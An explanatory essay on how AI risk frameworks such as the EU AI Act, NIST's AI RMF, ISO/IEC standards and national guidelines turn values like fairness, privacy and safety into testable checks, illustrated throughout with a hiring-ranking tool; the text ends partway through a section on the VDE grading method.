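# How AI risk frameworks turn societal values into checks on the development and deployment of AI systems

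## What an AI risk framework is and where values enter it

An AI risk framework is a law, standard or guidance document that sets out how an organisation should identify, judge and reduce the risks of an AI system. Governments, standards bodies and international organisations have been writing them in earnest since about 2019. Most name values to protect, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and then set tasks such as recording the system's purpose, looking for ways it could hurt people, testing it, keeping records and monitoring it in use. Turning the values into tasks is harder than agreeing on them. For fairness, a company needs to know what to measure and which result would delay the product's release.

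*AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unaltered copy of the international standard ISO/IEC 5338, lists several reasons why AI needs risk documents separate from those for ordinary software. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its outputs are probabilistic, so some will be wrong even when nothing has broken. Its performance can decay as the world changes and no longer matches its training data. Because it can also take over decisions that people used to make, the standard calls for extra attention to fairness, safety, privacy and other properties, with more attention where the system could do more harm.

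### The example: ranking job applications

Suppose a software company trains a model on past job applications and the hiring decisions that followed, then sells it to an employer as a recruiting tool. When a vacancy attracts more applications than anyone has time to read, the tool ranks them, and a recruiter invites people from the top of the list to interview.

Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), the software company is the provider because it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. An employer that built its own ranking tool would be both.

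Applicants have the most to lose, especially those ranked so low that no human reads their applications. If the model has learned a past preference for men, or for people without career gaps, it will rank whole groups lower. The system also affects people who never applied to this employer but whose old applications are in the training data. Recruiters are formally in charge of the choice, but the ranking largely determines it.

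Fairness is the most obvious value at stake when an employer uses AI to rank job applicants. Privacy also matters because a CV can reveal a person's age, health or family circumstances. A rejected applicant may want to know why (transparency) and whom to complain to (accountability), and someone at the employer should be able to overrule a bad ranking (human oversight). Physical safety, which dominates the frameworks for cars and medical devices, is hardly relevant here.

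### The basic risk process

In most frameworks, a risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) splits risk assessment into identification (finding possible sources of harm) and analysis (estimating likelihood and severity).

Suppose the past decisions in the training data favoured men. The model may then rank women below equally qualified men, and some women would miss out on interviews. The provider identifies this possible harm and estimates how often it would happen and how serious it would be. It then tries to reduce the risk, perhaps by removing certain inputs, retraining on more balanced data, or telling the employer to have a recruiter read a sample of the low-ranked applications. Some risk nearly always remains, and the provider uses rules called risk acceptability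 criteria to decide whether it can accept this residual risk. If it cannot, it tries to reduce the risk further or keeps the system off the market.

Frameworks divide this process into different steps. *Advancing accountability in AI*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares and coordinates policy, has four: defining the scope, context and criteria; assessing the risks; treating them; and governing the whole process through monitoring, documentation and consultation. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) goes from system definition through risk analysis and evaluation to risk control. The labels matter little, but the OECD is right to put the criteria at the start, because an organisation that waits for its test results before choosing the criteria can choose ones that the results satisfy.

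Likelihood and severity call for different kinds of judgement. The provider can estimate likelihood, at least roughly, by running the model on test applications and counting how often the harm occurs. Testing cannot show how bad it is to lose an interview because of one's sex, or whether that is worse than a leaked CV, so the organisation has to decide that from its own values or follow the law. Small risks can also add up to a larger one, so the OECD's assessment step covers harm at the individual, aggregate and societal levels. One missed interview is a small loss, but if most employers in a town buy the same ranking tool, the same people may be denied interviews at all of them.

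### Principles, frameworks, standards and laws

People use "framework" loosely for at least four kinds of document, which differ considerably in how much they require and who they apply to.

A statement of principles does little more than name values. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's expert group on AI published in April 2019, is a fairly detailed example. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, the group started from the idea that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and drew from it seven requirements, one of which covers diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The provider of the ranking tool learns from this requirement that the tool must not unfairly disadvantage vulnerable groups, but not how big a difference between groups counts as unfair. The guidelines also carry no penalty for ignoring them, though discrimination law may impose one.

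A voluntary framework adds a method for managing risk. The standard example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published in 2023 by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policy), map (work out the context and who could be affected), measure (assess the risks, with metrics where possible) and manage (act on them). NIST wrote it for organisations of any size in any sector, so it cannot give much guidance on a specific use such as ranking job applicants.

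Technical standards are worded more tightly. ISO and IEC, the two bodies behind many of the world's technical standards, publish ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. Adoption is voluntary. An organisation that adopts the standard can have an outside auditor certify that it conforms, and customers can ask for that certificate. But the certificate covers how the organisation works, so a certified provider could still sell a biased ranking tool.

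The EU AI Act is a law, so the organisations it covers must comply with it. It bans some uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, requires disclosure for others such as chatbots, and places almost no requirements on the rest. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. Before the system goes on the EU market, it must also pass a conformity assessment, which shows whether it meets the legal requirements.

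In practice, the four kinds mix. The AI Act leaves much technical detail to European standards, so a provider may spend more time reading the standards than the Act. An employer can also write NIST's voluntary framework into a purchasing contract, which makes it binding on the provider that signs.

### A short history

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019, the year of the EU ethics guidelines, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both followed in 2023. The EU published the finished Act in July 2024 and amended it two years later through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, dated 8 July 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the two main changes were to postpone the duties for high-risk systems and to ban certain uses of AI to make sexual deepfakes. One reason for the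 delay was that the supporting standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised in October 2026, records that the first standard came out only that month and that the rules for uses such as hiring now apply from December 2027. In the United States, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework, and NIST is still working on the new version. The values in a framework can therefore change with the government, without any change in the technology.

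### The lifecycle and who acts in it

Frameworks attach their tasks to stages in a system's life. The most common set of stages comes from ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which lists eight. Two of these, continuous validation and re-evaluation, concern a system already in use, so the table includes them in operation and monitoring for simplicity. It applies the resulting six stages to the ranking tool.

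| Stage | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Someone decides what the tool is for, whom it will affect and whether AI suits the job | Provider |
| Design and development | A team gathers past applications, chooses the inputs and trains the model | Provider |
| Verification and validation | Testers check the tool against its requirements and its purpose | Provider, sometimes with an outside assessor |
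| Deployment | The tool goes into the employer's recruitment software, and recruiters learn to use it | Provider supplies the tool and instructions; deployer installs it and trains staff |
| Operation and monitoring | Recruiters use the rankings; both organisations watch for errors and for changes in the applicants | Deployer uses and oversees the tool; provider collects reports and fixes faults |
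| Retirement | The employer stops using the tool, and both organisations archive or delete the data | Deployer and provider |

Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. The ranking tool could pass verification but fail validation. If the requirement was to predict whom the employer would have hired in the past, a model that reproduces the employer's old prejudices would meet it.

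The provider and deployer also know different things. The provider has the model and the training data but never meets the applicants, while the employer sees the applicants but usually can't look inside the model. Monitoring therefore depends on each telling the other things that may be embarrassing or commercially sensitive. ISO/IEC calls the person affected by the system the "AI subject", which here is the applicant, who does not act at any stage in the table above.

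The boundaries between stages are approximate. The Australian government's *AI system lifecycle* has only three phases (discover, operate and retire) and puts design, data, training and evaluation all in the first. Stages can also overlap. *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (2024) observes that verification often happens alongside development, and that developers build in the means of monitoring before deployment. *Fair by design* (2024) describes how a significant update may send a project back to its first planning questions, including whether an AI system is an appropriate intervention at all. If the provider retrained the ranking tool to screen for a different kind of job, the old test results would be little evidence of how well the new version works.

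### Three places where a value enters

A value can enter a framework as something that an AI system might damage. The AI Act protects health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, including a job applicant's right not to suffer discrimination. NIST's framework is broader and counts harm to organisations as well as to individuals, communities and the environment. If a hiring system rejects a good candidate, the employer's loss of that candidate counts alongside the candidate's loss of a job, and someone has to decide how much importance to give each.

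Frameworks also express values as properties that the system must have. NIST's list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI includes privacy-enhanced, and fair "with their harmful biases managed". A property is easier to test than a harm, because the provider can examine the tool without following thousands of applicants through their careers. But a tool can have the property without preventing the harm. For example, it might place men and women at the top of the list in equal proportions while the recruiter still invites mostly men to interviews.

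Finally, a value can be a condition in a gate, a checkpoint that a project must pass before moving to the next stage. In *AI Asset Management for Manufacturing (AIM4M)* (2025), a process model for factories, a project remains a prototype until it passes the first gate, and then it gets the resources for full-scale development. The provider of the ranking tool could set a gate before release by refusing to sell the tool until the gap between groups falls below a stated limit. Governments can also set gates. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a Canadian directive under which any federal project that automates a decision about people must first complete an impact assessment, which scores the project from Level I to Level IV. Projects at higher levels must meet stricter requirements, such as outside peer review.

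Gates are the points where a value can stop an AI system from being developed or deployed, so their wording matters. "The provider has carried out a fairness assessment" and "the fairness assessment found no gap above the limit" look similar on a checklist, but the first requires only that an assessment took place. A ranking tool that puts nearly every woman at the bottom of the list would meet that requirement once it had been assessed.

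## How value categories are defined and compared across standards

A provider has to know what counts as unfair before it can set a limit on unfairness, and it would naturally look to the list of values in the framework it follows. Nearly every official list covers fairness, privacy and safety, but the descriptions of these values vary a good deal, mostly because diplomats, engineers and lawyers wrote the lists for different purposes.

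### Where the main lists come from

Governments negotiated the OECD's AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The five principles are inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The human rights principle covers much of what people argue about in AI ethics. Broad principles are easier for governments to sign, and more than forty have signed these, but they give a software company little practical guidance.

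UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which its 193 member states adopted in 2021, is broader still. Its four values and ten principles extend to flourishing ecosystems, peaceful societies and public understanding of AI. This is probably partly because many member states worry more about lacking access to good models than about bias.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, privacy and personal data protection, reliability, and safe innovation. The Council also offers an optional method for assessing impacts, HUDERIA. The convention binds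 the states that ratify it, so it would affect the provider of the ranking tool only through national law.

NIST's list of seven characteristics owes more to quality engineering. A trustworthy system does its job dependably, which NIST calls being "valid and reliable", and safely. It withstands attacks and recovers from mishaps. People can find out how it was made and who answers for it, and they can understand its outputs. It also protects privacy and is fair, with harmful bias kept in check. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that explains the seven, makes "valid and reliable" the base for all the others. That is sensible, since a ranking tool that can't tell strong applicants from weak ones is useless however well it protects their data. NIST took its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety from an ISO/IEC vocabulary. NIST gives no comparable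 definition of fairness, and warns that perceptions of it differ among cultures and may shift with the application.

ISO/IEC's lists mix values with things an organisation needs to function. An annex to the management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, suggests eleven objectives, which include fairness, privacy and safety as well as maintainability, AI expertise and the quality of training data. Each organisation chooses the objectives that suit it.

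The EU AI Act combines two bodies of law that were largely separate: product safety law, which sets requirements that products such as toys and machines must meet before they can be sold, and fundamental rights law, which traditionally protects people against the state. The Act therefore protects health, safety and the rights in the EU Charter by regulating a product. Its detailed duties resemble product law much more than a list of values. Irigoyen and colleagues count seven for high-risk systems: data governance, risk management, documentation and record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy with robustness and cybersecurity, and quality management. Fairness and privacy are not on that list, although the EU expert group had used both as headings in 2019. Fairness is covered mainly by the data governance duty, which requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to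 lead to unlawful discrimination. Privacy depends largely on the GDPR, the EU's separate data protection law.

### National lists

Countries tend to borrow the international headings and then add their own priorities, as India has done. Irigoyen and colleagues describe an older roadmap from NITI Aayog, an Indian government think tank, that drew seven principles, including privacy, from the constitution. In November 2025, India's IT ministry published new AI Governance Guidelines with seven "sutras". One is "innovation over restraint", which few other countries would call a principle of AI ethics. Privacy no longer has its own heading, perhaps because India had passed a data protection law in the meantime.

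Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries issued in 2024 and have updated since, contain ten principles. These include innovation, fairness and fair competition, and "fair" has unrelated meanings in the last two. South Korea's AI Basic Act, a statute in force since January 2026, has an article on ethics principles that covers safety and reliability, accessibility, and contribution to human life and prosperity. The Act's heavier duties apply to "high-impact" uses, including hiring.

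China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2025, starts from risks instead of values. It sorts them into risks within the technology, risks from its use, and knock-on risks to society. It lists discrimination and misuse of personal data among many other risks.

Singapore and Australia have been shifting their AI guidance from values to tasks. Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, has eleven principles with numbered checks under them, but the country's January 2026 framework for AI agents is organised around four tasks, such as limiting risks in advance and keeping humans accountable. Australia still has the eight ethics principles it published in 2019. Its October 2025 Guidance for AI Adoption has six practices, including deciding who is accountable and maintaining human control. Tasks are easier to audit than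 values, but an Australian company that reads only the six practices may never consider what it is supposed to be fair about.

| Text | Fairness | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Part of the human rights heading | Part of the human rights heading | With robustness and security |
| UNESCO recommendation | With non-discrimination | As a right, with data protection | With security |
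| Council of Europe convention | As equality and non-discrimination | With personal data protection | Only as "safe innovation" |
| NIST | "Fair", with harmful bias managed | "Privacy-enhanced" | "Safe" |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Own objective | Own objective | Own objective |
| EU AI Act | Through the Charter and the data duty | Through the Charter and the GDPR | Named with health as an aim of the law |
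| China, Framework 2.0 | Discrimination as a risk | Misuse and leaks of data as risks | In the title |
| India, 2025 guidelines | With equity | No heading | With resilience and sustainability |
| Singapore, AI Verify | Own principle | No heading; nearest is data governance | Own principle |
| Japan, business guidelines | Own principle | Own principle | Own principle |
| South Korea, ethics article of the AI Basic Act | No heading; nearest is accessibility | No heading | With reliability |
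| Australia, ethics principles | Own principle | With security | With reliability |

If a cell in the table is empty, a company working only from that country's AI document would not come across the value. The country may still protect it through other laws. South Korea, for example, has had a strict privacy law for years.

### Fairness

The EU's version of fairness relies on discrimination law. The AI Act's preamble restates the expert group's requirement that developers should promote equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity, and avoid "unfair biases that are prohibited by Union or national law". This reference to law is useful because people can eventually find out from statutes and court rulings what counts as unfair.

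For NIST, fairness "includes concerns for equality and equity", whether or not a statute covers them. NIST also notes that a system can make balanced predictions across groups and still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. It divides bias into three kinds, none of which requires prejudice or intent. All three could affect the ranking tool. If an employer has promoted mostly men for decades, its records contain systemic bias. If the training data contain very few women engineers, the model's estimates for them will be poor, which is a statistical bias. If recruiters trust the top of the list more than they should, that is a human-cognitive bias, which retraining the model will not remove.

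ISO/IEC's concepts standard uses "bias" as a neutral technical term, defining it as a "systematic difference in treatment" of certain people, groups or objects compared with others. On that definition, ranking qualified applicants above unqualified ones is bias, and a ranking tool would be useless without it. NIST therefore has to specify "harmful" bias.

UNESCO's text also calls for social justice and for making the benefits of AI available to everyone, including people in poorer countries. A provider could remove all discrimination from its tool and still do little about how those benefits are distributed.

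These differences can change how a product is judged. If a hiring tool marks down graduates of little-known universities, that is bias in the ISO/IEC sense, and a reader of UNESCO's recommendation might well call it unjust. But EU employment law prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age, not the university a person attended. A rejected graduate would have to show that the practice puts one of the protected groups at a disadvantage. Japan's guidelines accept that some bias is unavoidable and leave the company to judge whether what remains is acceptable.

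### Privacy

NIST and UNESCO agree more on why privacy matters than on what it means in practice. NIST connects privacy to "human autonomy, identity, and dignity", and UNESCO's recommendation calls it an essential right for nearly the same reasons. NIST's examples of privacy are freedom from intrusion, limits on observation, and people's control over facts about themselves. It suggests mostly technical remedies, such as removing identifying details or releasing only aggregated results.

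The EU Charter separates the right to private and family life from the right to the protection of personal data. Under the second right, organisations must process personal data fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legal basis. People may see the data collected about them and have errors corrected, and an independent authority must supervise compliance.

The ranking tool's training data, for example, includes old applications that people submitted for a particular job and that a software company uses years later to build a commercial product. An engineer following NIST's list might delete the names and addresses, encrypt the rest and reasonably consider the system privacy-enhanced. A European lawyer would first ask whether the company had any right to use the applications for this purpose, which it could lack even if the data were well encrypted.

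AI can also put privacy at risk without leaking any data. For example, a model might infer from a gap in a CV that an applicant has had a child. NIST counts such inferences as a new privacy risk of AI, but an organisation that thinks of privacy as preventing data breaches would have no reason to report them.

Standards also differ in what they group under privacy. The EU expert group's requirement is called "privacy and data governance" and, as Irigoyen and colleagues summarise it, includes data quality and integrity. A wrong employment date on a CV therefore falls under that requirement, but under accuracy in NIST's framework. Singapore's AI Verify has a heading for data governance but none for privacy.

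### Safety

Of the three words, safety has the widest range of meanings. NIST uses the ISO/IEC definition, by which a safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state where "human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". This is the sense used in industrial safety. The ranking tool easily meets this definition because a bad ranking does not physically hurt anyone.

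ISO/IEC's general guide for people who write safety standards defines safety differently, as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". This definition doesn't list what should be protected, and it depends on a judgement about how much risk people should tolerate. The OECD's principle also depends on a judgement, since under it systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks. Two engineers could agree on every measurement of a system and still disagree about whether it is safe in this sense.

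UNESCO's recommendation equates safety risks with "unwanted harms". Under this definition, losing an interview because of one's sex would count as a safety risk, so the definition barely distinguishes safety from fairness. The definitions used by Japan and South Korea fall between this one and a definition limited to physical harm, since both include mental as well as physical harm.

In China, safety also covers what a system is allowed to express. The word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese regulators use it for the security of the state and of public opinion as well as for protection from accidents. The 2023 rules for generative AI services prohibit content that incites subversion of state power, and, as Irigoyen and colleagues note, they require a security evaluation for services capable of shaping public opinion or mobilising society. Developers have to give figures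 for how often their models produce forbidden content. A Chinese chatbot that gave an accurate account of a banned political subject could fail its safety assessment even if it endangered no one's life, health or property.

Institutions outside China also treat content as a safety matter. When the OECD's members revised their principles in 2024, they added a sentence on "information integrity" under robustness, security and safety, with a proviso about freedom of expression. Western AI companies also routinely use "safety" to mean that a model refuses to write certain things. The differences lie in which content is forbidden and who chooses it. A Chinese and a European official who agree that AI must be safe agree about preventing battery explosions and probably about withholding instructions for making weapons, but they may not agree about much else.

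### How a crosswalk is made

Companies that sell in several countries don't want to start over with each new framework, so governments and standards bodies publish crosswalks, which are tables that match the parts of one framework to the parts of another. NIST published an early draft of one that compares its characteristics of trustworthy AI with the OECD recommendation, the then-proposed EU AI Act, a US executive order on federal agencies' use of AI, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document.

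1. Choose a base document and turn its parts into rows. NIST used its own characteristics. This choice matters more than it seems to, because a value that appears only in one of the other documents gets no row of its own.
2. Choose the version of each document to compare. NIST had only the proposed AI Act, which lawmakers later changed, so the EU column was out of date within about a year.
3. Go through the other documents for matching words or passages and copy them into the row. Next to "valid and reliable" NIST put "robustness", "validation" and "accuracy" from the proposed Act, and "purposeful and performance driven" from the executive order. Next to "safe" it put "safety" from the Act and "safe and effective" from the Blueprint.
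4. Publish the draft, collect comments and revise it.

In the "safe" row, "safe and effective" is a broader idea than "safe", because a system can be harmless without being useful. The table has no place to record that difference, which is a weakness of the method. A later crosswalk between NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute is better because it compares terminology first and then concepts, and NIST's *Crosswalk of Concepts* has a column for similarities and differences. But according to a footnote, "No differences noted" does not imply that there are none.

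Other crosswalks match tasks instead of values, with very uneven precision. NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 is fairly exact. It matches three clauses on assessing and treating risk to the task of deciding how much risk management an organisation needs. By contrast, the October 2023 crosswalk between NIST (2023) and Singapore's AI Verify matches one NIST item, on having policies and procedures in place, to checks under nine headings, from transparency to human oversight. A company that had done everything in the NIST item would still have to check all nine headings to find what was missing.

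*Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the crosswalk's purpose as showing how adopting one framework can help to meet the criteria of the other. A crosswalk is useful for finding related passages, but it is weak evidence of compliance because a match means only that two passages deal with the same subject. The people who make crosswalks also tend to want the frameworks to fit together. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* credits several crosswalks to the bodies behind the framework being compared with NIST's, including Singapore's regulator and a Korean standards association.

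Governments have tried to go beyond matching terms across standards by agreeing on shared definitions. The EU–US Trade and Technology Council (TTC, 2022) planned "interoperable definitions" of terms such as trustworthy, risk, harm, bias and safety. These would help EU and US engineers understand each other, but they could not change what "discrimination" means in an EU statute, which courts decide.

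### Matching a right to a property

That limit matters most when a crosswalk matches a legal right with a technical property. For example, matching the Charter's right not to suffer discrimination with NIST's "fair with harmful bias managed" leaves out several things that a rejected applicant would care about. The two do share a lot of evidence, so someone who has checked one has less work left to check the other.

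The right not to be discriminated against belongs to each person, while testers establish fairness as a property of a system, using averages over many applicants. A tool could select men and women at the same rate and still violate one woman's right by ranking her last because she was pregnant.

A measurement of the gap between groups can also flag a lawful requirement in the same way as an unlawful one, because it can't account for the employer's justification. EU law allows some practices that put a group at a disadvantage if the employer has a legitimate aim and the practice is appropriate and necessary for it. For example, a fire service may need applicants who can carry heavy equipment, even if fewer women than men pass a test of this.

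A voluntary framework and a legal right also differ in who decides. NIST calls for human judgement in choosing the metrics and "the precise threshold values for those metrics", and because its framework is voluntary, the organisation itself makes that judgement. With a legal right, the organisation decides first, but a court can overrule it and award compensation. NIST observes that transparency is often necessary for redress, but its framework doesn't entitle the applicant to a remedy or make anyone responsible for providing one.

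The property is useful because a provider can measure it before release, whereas a court usually acts after somebody has suffered the harm, found out about it and paid a lawyer. Most rejected applicants never learn that a model ranked them. A bad result is therefore a good reason to look for a violation of rights, but a good result doesn't show that there was none.

### What researchers found by comparing frameworks

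The best-known count of AI risk frameworks comes from *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023). In November 2022, the researchers searched academic databases and the web for frameworks with reasonably concrete methods for assessing AI risk. They left out academic proposals because they wanted frameworks in practical use, and ended up with 16, nine of them published by governments. They then matched the values in each framework to Australia's eight ethics principles, which makes the study a crosswalk with those principles as the base document.

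Eleven of the 16 named their principles. All 11 covered human-centred values and the well-being of people, society and the environment. Ten covered fairness; the exception was a well-being guide from the engineering association IEEE. Nine covered privacy and security, and eight covered accountability. Only five covered contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and seek redress, which may be the most useful of these principles to the rejected applicant.

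Only five frameworks organised their questions by principle, the same five that covered contestability. In the others, a reader who wanted to check fairness would have to pick the relevant questions out of a general questionnaire.

The counts depend on how generously the researchers read each text. Xia and colleagues credited NIST's framework, then still a draft, with all eight principles. The final version has no heading for contestability, and its chapter on values comes closest to it in the remark about redress under transparency. A stricter reader could have counted four principles. The researchers gave the New South Wales framework no credit for contestability, even though the eight principles they used for the comparison are Australia's own. The sixteen frameworks from 2022 also don't show what is in use now that the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and newer Asian texts have appeared.

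Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) compared frameworks qualitatively in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*. They are practitioners, four of the five from Google, and they chose the ten pieces of advice they repeated most often. They mainly propose replacing the competing lists with international human rights, which courts and UN bodies have interpreted for decades. They would treat democracy and public health as part of human rights, because giving each a separate heading leads companies to assess the same harm twice.

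They also looked at which AI frameworks build on the UN and OECD standards for responsible business. The OECD's revised AI principles refer to the OECD standards. The AI Act and NIST's framework refer to neither set of standards. In 2024, the US State Department tried to close that gap for the NIST framework with a human rights supplement, which it has since archived.

A single list would save large companies a lot of paperwork. The argument about interpretation is good because "non-discrimination" has case law behind it and "fair with harmful bias managed" has none. The argument about duplication is less convincing. If ranking tools at many employers gradually made a town's workforce more alike, that could harm the town without violating any identifiable applicant's rights.

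More recent comparisons also show agreement on headings. In 2026, Irigoyen and colleagues put four lists of AI risks in one table. All four include fairness or discrimination, and three include privacy. The fourth has 13 categories of large-scale risk, including warfare and harm to non-humans, and privacy would presumably come under fundamental rights. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, instead compared frameworks by NIST's four functions. This helps a company plan its work, but two frameworks could match in all four functions and still define fairness differently.

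### How politics changes a list

Politics also affects which values these lists include. In May 2024, the OECD's members, including the United States, added a passage on misinformation and disinformation to the principle on human rights and democratic values. But in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to drop misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

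The plan's stated aims were to protect free speech and make sure AI bought by the government reflects truth rather than "social engineering agendas". An executive order issued the same day gave the example of an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's founders. The serious argument behind these aims is that "equity" is a contested political idea in the United States, so a government agency that puts it into a technical framework takes a side while appearing neutral.

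Critics replied that the order also takes a side. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to resist what he saw as government pressure on speech. A practical objection is that companies may stop comparing how a ranking tool treats different groups if the vocabulary for doing so becomes politically awkward. Employers can't find out whether a tool discriminates without those comparisons. They would still be subject to US discrimination law but would know less about their own risk.

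The instruction doesn't make clear how much the revision will change. NIST's chapter on its seven characteristics doesn't contain the words "misinformation" or "climate". Its fairness entry mentions equity, so a narrow edit would change a few words there, while a broad one might rewrite the entry. The revision is most likely to affect an item in the part on governance that calls for workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* still included that item in August 2025, after the White House had published its plan.

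While the revision is under way, NIST has kept building on the 2023 text. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes a supplement for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, that will use the existing characteristics. It discusses safety, security and explainability at length but never mentions fairness or privacy. The omission could reflect when the note was written, but a note about power grids might have left them out anyway.

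Even the name of the technology is in dispute. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 for federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Dickey's *AI by any other name* points out that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. By the next day, NIST had renamed its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". In December, Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reported that some agencies were still using "AI".

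The revision is a bigger problem for the provider of the ranking tool than the change of name. An employer's contract may require the provider to follow "the NIST framework", and once NIST publishes the new version, the two could disagree about which definition of fairness they had agreed to. Specifying version 1.0 in the contract avoids this disagreement.

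## How a value becomes a requirement that can be tested

Even if the provider and the employer agree on a definition of fairness, a tester still needs a measure, a set of test data and a pass mark. Choosing these takes a series of decisions, most of which aren't technical. Three published methods put these decisions in order so that other people can follow them and object to them.

### Van de Poel's hierarchy

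Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, proposed a hierarchy with three levels in 2013. The top level is a value. The norms below it describe what respecting the value involves in a particular setting, and each norm has design requirements that an engineer can build to. One of his examples is housing for hens, according to the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018). The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. Welfare is hard to measure, but the requirements under that norm are easy to measure: at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

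The method takes in a value and some knowledge of the setting, and produces a list of requirements that each lead back to the value. For the ranking tool, the steps could go like this:

1. The provider decides what it means by fairness, for example that people who can do the job should have the same chance of an interview whatever their sex.
2. It writes norms for this setting. One might be that the tool should find qualified women as reliably as it finds qualified men.
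3. It turns each norm into requirements. In the test data, say, the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects must not differ between men and women by more than five percentage points.

The first step is easy to skip, and the Institute's blog post criticizes van de Poel's own diagram for leaving it out. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) shows why the step matters by comparing three conceptions of privacy. If privacy means secrecy, a health app should collect little data and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs a screen where users choose what to share and a database that records their choices. If it means contextual integrity, data should flow only where people would find it appropriate, so medical data may go to a doctor but not to an employer. Under the last two conceptions, reusing old applications to train the ranking tool is a problem even if the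 applications stay secret.

Logic alone doesn't determine how to get from one level to the next. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) break privacy down into informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. They then turn consent into an explicit opt-in, and confidentiality into encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it. They stress that these norms might be insufficient or irrelevant in another context, and that people may reject the breakdown. The hierarchy at least shows people where they disagree. An employer and a group representing applicants might accept the same norm and argue only about the five percentage points, which is a narrower argument than one about fairness in general.

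The hierarchy can also be used from the bottom up, to ask what a requirement is for. Suppose the provider inherits a requirement to delete first names before training. Deleting them helps a little if the goal is privacy, but may achieve almost nothing if the goal is fairness, because the model can still guess an applicant's sex from hobbies, career gaps or the name of a school.

A listener at van de Poel's lecture asked whether someone who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel acknowledged that his approach doesn't cover that question. It also doesn't cover whether an employer should use a machine to rank people.

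A real project can produce long lists of values and norms. Amin's (2024) master's thesis, *Design guidelines to protect stakeholders' values in AI systems*, applied the approach to a system that helps a Japanese life insurer assess applicants. Amin began with 13 values and, with eight participants, derived 54 norms. Of these, 23 concerned the organisation's process and 31 concerned things that someone could assess in the data or the model. Checking the 31 against stakeholders' criteria left 21 to turn into design requirements. All the participants came from inside the organisation, so no customer had a say in which norms were kept.

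### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

In April 2022, the German electrical engineering association VDE published a more prescriptive method, VDE SPEC 90012. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) wrote the specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, with experts from companies such as BASF, Siemens and SAP. The method has four levels instead of three. A value is again a general concern, and criteria define what fulfils or violates it. People usually can't observe a criterion directly, so each criterion has indicators, which are questions about the system. Each indicator has observables, which are the possible answers, graded from A (best) to G (worst).

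The input is evidence about a product, mostly documents, and the output is a grade for each of five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Here is one path through the fairness part:

| Level | Entry in the VDE document |
|---|---|
| Value | Fairness |
| Criterion | Assuring fairness during development |
| Indicator | Are metrics in place to track and evaluate fairness? |
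| Observable, grade E | One metric is in place |
| Observable, grade C | Several metrics match the provider's fairness definition throughout the lifecycle |
| Observable, grade A | As for C, and the provider developed the metrics with the affected groups, documented them well and made them public |
| Observable, grade G | No metrics |

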